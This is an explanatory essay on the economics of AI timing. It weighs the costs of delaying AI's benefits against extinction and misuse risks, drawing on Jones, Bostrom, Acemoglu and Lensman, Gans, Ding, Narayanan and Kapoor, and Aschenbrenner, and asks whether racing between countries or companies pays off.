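People who want faster AI development give three main reasons. People lose a year of benefits for each year of waiting. A country that falls behind in AI may fall behind economically. And a rival that builds the most advanced AI first may gain a military or research lead that nobody else can overcome. The last two are arguments for racing, which means developing AI faster than one otherwise would for fear that a rival will get there first.

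If AI's benefits take a long time to arrive, postponing them by another year does less harm, though it still does some. Being first to build a model also matters less to a country's economy. But the long wait hardly affects the military argument, since an attacker doesn't need hospitals and insurers to reorganize first.

### What a year's postponement costs

Suppose AI will bring benefits worth B a year, starting in L years and continuing indefinitely. If people discount the future at a rate r, those benefits are worth (B/r)e^(−rL) today. Postponing them by a year replaces L with L + 1, which costs

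(B/r)e^(−rL)(1 − e^(−r))

With r at 4%, a year's postponement costs about 0.9B if the benefits are 2 years away and 0.44B if they are 20 years away. If B is $300 billion, or about 1% of US GDP, those costs are roughly $270 billion and $130 billion. The longer wait roughly halves the cost, but $130 billion is still a large loss.

The formula assumes that slowing AI development by a year also postpones the benefits by a year. Whether it does depends on what is delaying the benefits, which usually matters more than the discounting. Suppose an insurer could redesign its claims department around the models of 2026, but needs until 2032 to retrain its staff and agree on new procedures. If the next model comes out in 2028 instead of 2027, the insurer still finishes in 2032 and loses almost nothing from the slower progress. If Furman is right that firms use only a small part of what existing models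 can do, many are probably in this position.

Now suppose the insurer can't start its redesign until a more reliable model exists, and the redesign then takes five years. If that model arrives in 2028 instead of 2027, the redesign ends in 2033 instead of 2032, and the whole loss in the formula remains. The same is true of drugs that only a better model could find. A clinical trial can't begin until someone has found the drug, so if the model arrives a year later, patients wait a year longer, however slow the trial is.

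Slower progress at the frontier therefore means that little benefit is lost for now wherever firms can reorganize with the models they have. The loss would grow as firms caught up and had less unused capability to draw on. It is also larger if the next model would speed up the reorganization.

### When the danger comes before the benefits

Most people who want to slow AI down worry about its dangers, which the formula leaves out. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction for each year of use. He values a year of life in the US at about six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of losing it is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so the 10% growth is worth it. If the risk were 2% a year, the loss would be equivalent to 12% of consumption, so people should not use the AI at all.

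As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, so at some point they should stop risking extinction for more growth. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. On the more cautious assumption that well-being has a ceiling however rich people get, they should stop after 4.5 years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

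Jones also considers a single risk that people take at the start. On the cautious assumption, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and even infinite wealth would justify only 7.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, they should accept up to 29%, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his argument mainly on longer lives. He notes that 170,000 people die every day and assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could cure aging. People alive today would then live another 1,400 years on average instead of 40. If every year of life counts equally, launching superintelligence raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years,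 the limit would be 33% (1 − 40/60).

Both models assume that the benefits start as soon as the AI launches. The last column below extends the models by keeping growth and death rates at their usual levels for the first 20 years after launch. Each figure is the highest extinction risk worth accepting if the only alternative is never to launch.

| Assumptions | Benefits start at once | Benefits start after 20 years |
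| --- | --- | --- |
| Jones, faster growth | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Jones, faster growth and half the death rate | 29% | 21% |
| Bostrom, future years count equally | 97% | 95% |
| Bostrom, future years discounted at 3% | 44% | 21% |

Anyone who discounts the future should accept much less risk if the danger is immediate and the benefits are 20 years away than if the benefits were also immediate. The delay barely matters to someone who values a year of life in the distant future as much as a year of life now.

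People can also delay the launch to make the AI safer. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, so waiting a year makes sense if it raises the chance of success by more than that. If the risk is 50% and a year of safety work cuts it by a tenth, the chance of success rises from 50% to 55%, which is well worth the wait. If the risk is only 10%, the same work raises the chance of success from 90% to 91%, too little to justify waiting. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk is very high and safety work is slow. He often favors developing advanced AI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely, because he expects researchers to learn most once they have the system to study.

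These results depend on counting only people who are already alive. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances, partly because he is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

The argument for speed is much weaker if future people count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion possible human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of 10 million years would lose less than 1% of the total. He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On this view, whether AI's benefits arrive in 2030 or 2050 hardly matters compared with whether people survive to enjoy them.

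### Slower adoption while people learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) examines how quickly industries should adopt a technology when nobody knows whether it will be harmful. It covers harms that people might survive but find hard to undo, such as disinformation that damages democracy.

In their main example, there is a 20% chance of serious harm, which would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the industries using the technology by then would be unable to go back. Each year without harm lowers the estimated chance of it, to about 8% after 20 years. It is therefore best to start with the industries where misuse would do the least damage and add the others gradually. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year instead of the usual 2%, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

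In this model, a better technology spreads more slowly for two reasons. It does more damage when someone misuses it, and it keeps improving whether or not an industry uses it. An industry that adopts AI in 2050 instead of 2040 gets the 2050 version and loses only ten years of use. Slowing research would sacrifice more, because it would also delay all the later improvements. The model therefore supports cautious adoption more than slower research.

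The 40 and 60 years also depend on large assumed damages, between one and five times the industry's output. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the harms equally fast however many industries use the technology. Gans (2024) examines what happens when people learn about harms in other ways. If they learn mainly from using AI, they learn little during a pause, and faster adoption would reveal problems sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, concludes that without such learning there is little case for a pause unless one is very worried.

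Both can be right about different harms. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps people break into computers, so a pause before release could teach them a lot. Someone has to watch students use AI for several years to find out whether they stop learning to write.

The time firms need to reorganize already slows adoption, so society gets some of this caution without a regulator. But firms start where they expect the most profit, and they bear only part of any damage. For example, a social media company might profit from a tool that floods its site with disinformation. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring a new technology from the riskiest industries until the danger looks small enough.

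### Being first and being rich

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains power by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than its rivals, and that where the technology was invented matters less. The older view is that countries rise by dominating the newest industries, as Britain did with textiles and steam engines. Ding objects that Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the US became the leading economic power. He attributes the American rise to the spread of machine-based manufacturing across many industries, which relied on large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but American firms put computers to wider use.

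Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give reasons to expect AI to spread slowly. They consider electricity and the internet normal too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. In slides based on the paper, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a language model, a company turns it into a product such as a code editor, and people start using and adapting to the product only after that. The argument doesn't require AI progress to be disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people who adopted their view because one new model disappointed them may have misunderstood that view.

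If Ding is right, a short lead in building models is worth little economically. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* estimates that US firms are seven months ahead of their Chinese competitors. If American firms then needed 15 years to reorganize around a new model and Chinese firms needed 10, China would finish more than four years earlier despite starting later. In *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, Culbreth (2026) quotes the Brookings Institution's Kyle Chan, who says that China is running "a different kind of race", aimed at using AI widely while the US pursues breakthroughs.

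This argument has weaknesses. Ding relies on three industrial revolutions, and the countries in them also differed in size, resources and war damage. Although a British factory could buy an American motor, a government that controls the best AI could keep it from its rivals, as the US already tries to do with advanced chips. If better models make reorganization much faster, the country with the best models might also be the first to put them to use.

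One country can gain economically from AI without another losing. If a French hospital uses an American model to treat patients sooner, both countries benefit. Competition between AI companies for market share is closer to a win-lose contest, and the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) thinks it is misleading to see governments as competing in the same way. It considers the idea of an arms race harmful to countries other than the US and China, because it makes their national interest look like choosing a side.

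Companies have reasons to race that don't apply to countries. An AI company can earn money while its customers are still reorganizing, and a long reorganization may strengthen its motive to be early. For example, an insurer that has spent five years building its procedures around one company's model would find it expensive to switch to another.

### Advantages that don't need wide adoption

The strongest reply to Ding is that some uses of AI need very few users. Aschenbrenner makes this case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI that can do the work of AI researchers to compress a decade of progress on algorithms into a year or less. A company with such AI could use it on its own computers, even if hospitals and insurers were slow to adopt AI. He thinks the resulting lead could become a decisive military advantage.

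Even a short lead could then matter a lot. Suppose one company automates its research seven months before its rival and then progresses ten times as fast. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader has made 70 months of progress at the old rate, or almost six years. If the rival then progresses equally fast, it is still only seven months behind, but for those seven months it faces a far more capable opponent.

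A tenfold speedup may be too much to expect. If AI made 80% of the research ten times as fast and left the other 20% unchanged, the bottleneck formula gives an overall speedup of about 3.6, and the gap would be about 25 months. With the doubling of speed that METR found at Anthropic, the gap would be 14 months. Rivals could shrink it further by copying or stealing the leader's work.

Militaries, too, often have to reorganize before new technology makes them more powerful. In 1940 France had at least as many tanks as Germany, but Germany had organized its tanks into fast divisions that coordinated by radio. An army that buys AI-guided drones still has to train its officers and change its plans. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether reaching AGI first would give a country a decisive advantage, and warns that a strategy based on an incomplete view could do more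 harm than the threat it is meant to counter.

Cyberattacks are a better example of an advantage that needs little adoption. A small team with one capable model could search thousands of networks for weaknesses. Defending those networks would take much more work, because every hospital, power company and town government would have to update its software, and some would have to replace equipment that was never designed to be secure. An AI system might find a flaw and write a fix overnight, but a hospital can't always shut down its machines to install it.

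AI's harms can arrive before its benefits. Bostrom expects that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they will probably rise. New weapons or political disorder could kill people quickly, while new medicines would still have to go through trials and reach patients around the world. So we can't infer from flat productivity figures that dangerous AI is years away.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow economic change doesn't settle the question of safety. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* explains that they argue separately about misuse, and that many readers accept their economics but not this argument. They want governments to invest heavily in resilience, meaning defenses spread across society, because keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands depends on a single barrier that may fail. But resilience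 also needs wide adoption. If organizations install defenses as slowly as they reorganize, attackers could have several years' advantage.

Racing doesn't clearly solve this problem. A country that develops powerful AI first could use it to strengthen its defenses before others can attack. Aschenbrenner also argues that a comfortable lead would leave time to make AI safe, and a company seven months ahead could in principle pause for seven months without falling behind. But racing makes the dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, leaving everyone less time to prepare. The leader also has a strong reason not to pause if doing so would let a rival win.

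### Starting early and wanting quick results

A long delay weakens some arguments for racing, but it can be a good reason to start early. If a country expects to have too few nurses by 2040, and its hospitals would need 12 years to reorganize around AI, they have to start by 2028. If they needed only three years, they could wait until 2037 and use better models. Similarly, a power company that needs ten years to replace vulnerable control systems should begin long before anyone has AI that can attack them.

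In these examples, starting early means training staff, replacing equipment and settling who is responsible for mistakes. None of that requires a country to develop more advanced models sooner, unless the existing ones aren't capable enough. A government could therefore speed up the use of AI in hospitals and still favor slower development of frontier models.

But politicians may want results sooner than retraining workers and reorganizing firms can provide them. A minister who faces an election in two years gets little credit for retraining nurses if the benefits come in 2040. A data center adds to GDP during construction, and a new model that beats a rival's makes the news the same day. Disappointing productivity figures may also lead officials to conclude that the models aren't good enough, and to pay for faster development when the problem is that firms haven't reorganized.

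According to the formula, impatient people should care less about racing for distant benefits. With r at 15% instead of 4%, delaying benefits that are 20 years away by another year loses only about 0.05B. In Bostrom's models, people who discount the future should launch superintelligence later if it only makes lives longer, since most of the extra years are far off, but sooner if it also makes life much better from the start. Impatient people may therefore want to race if they believe, even wrongly, that the benefits will come quickly.

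Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would be more useful. People are especially likely to think it was pointless if they judge it after a year or two, because neither the accidents it prevented nor most of the benefits it postponed would be visible by then.
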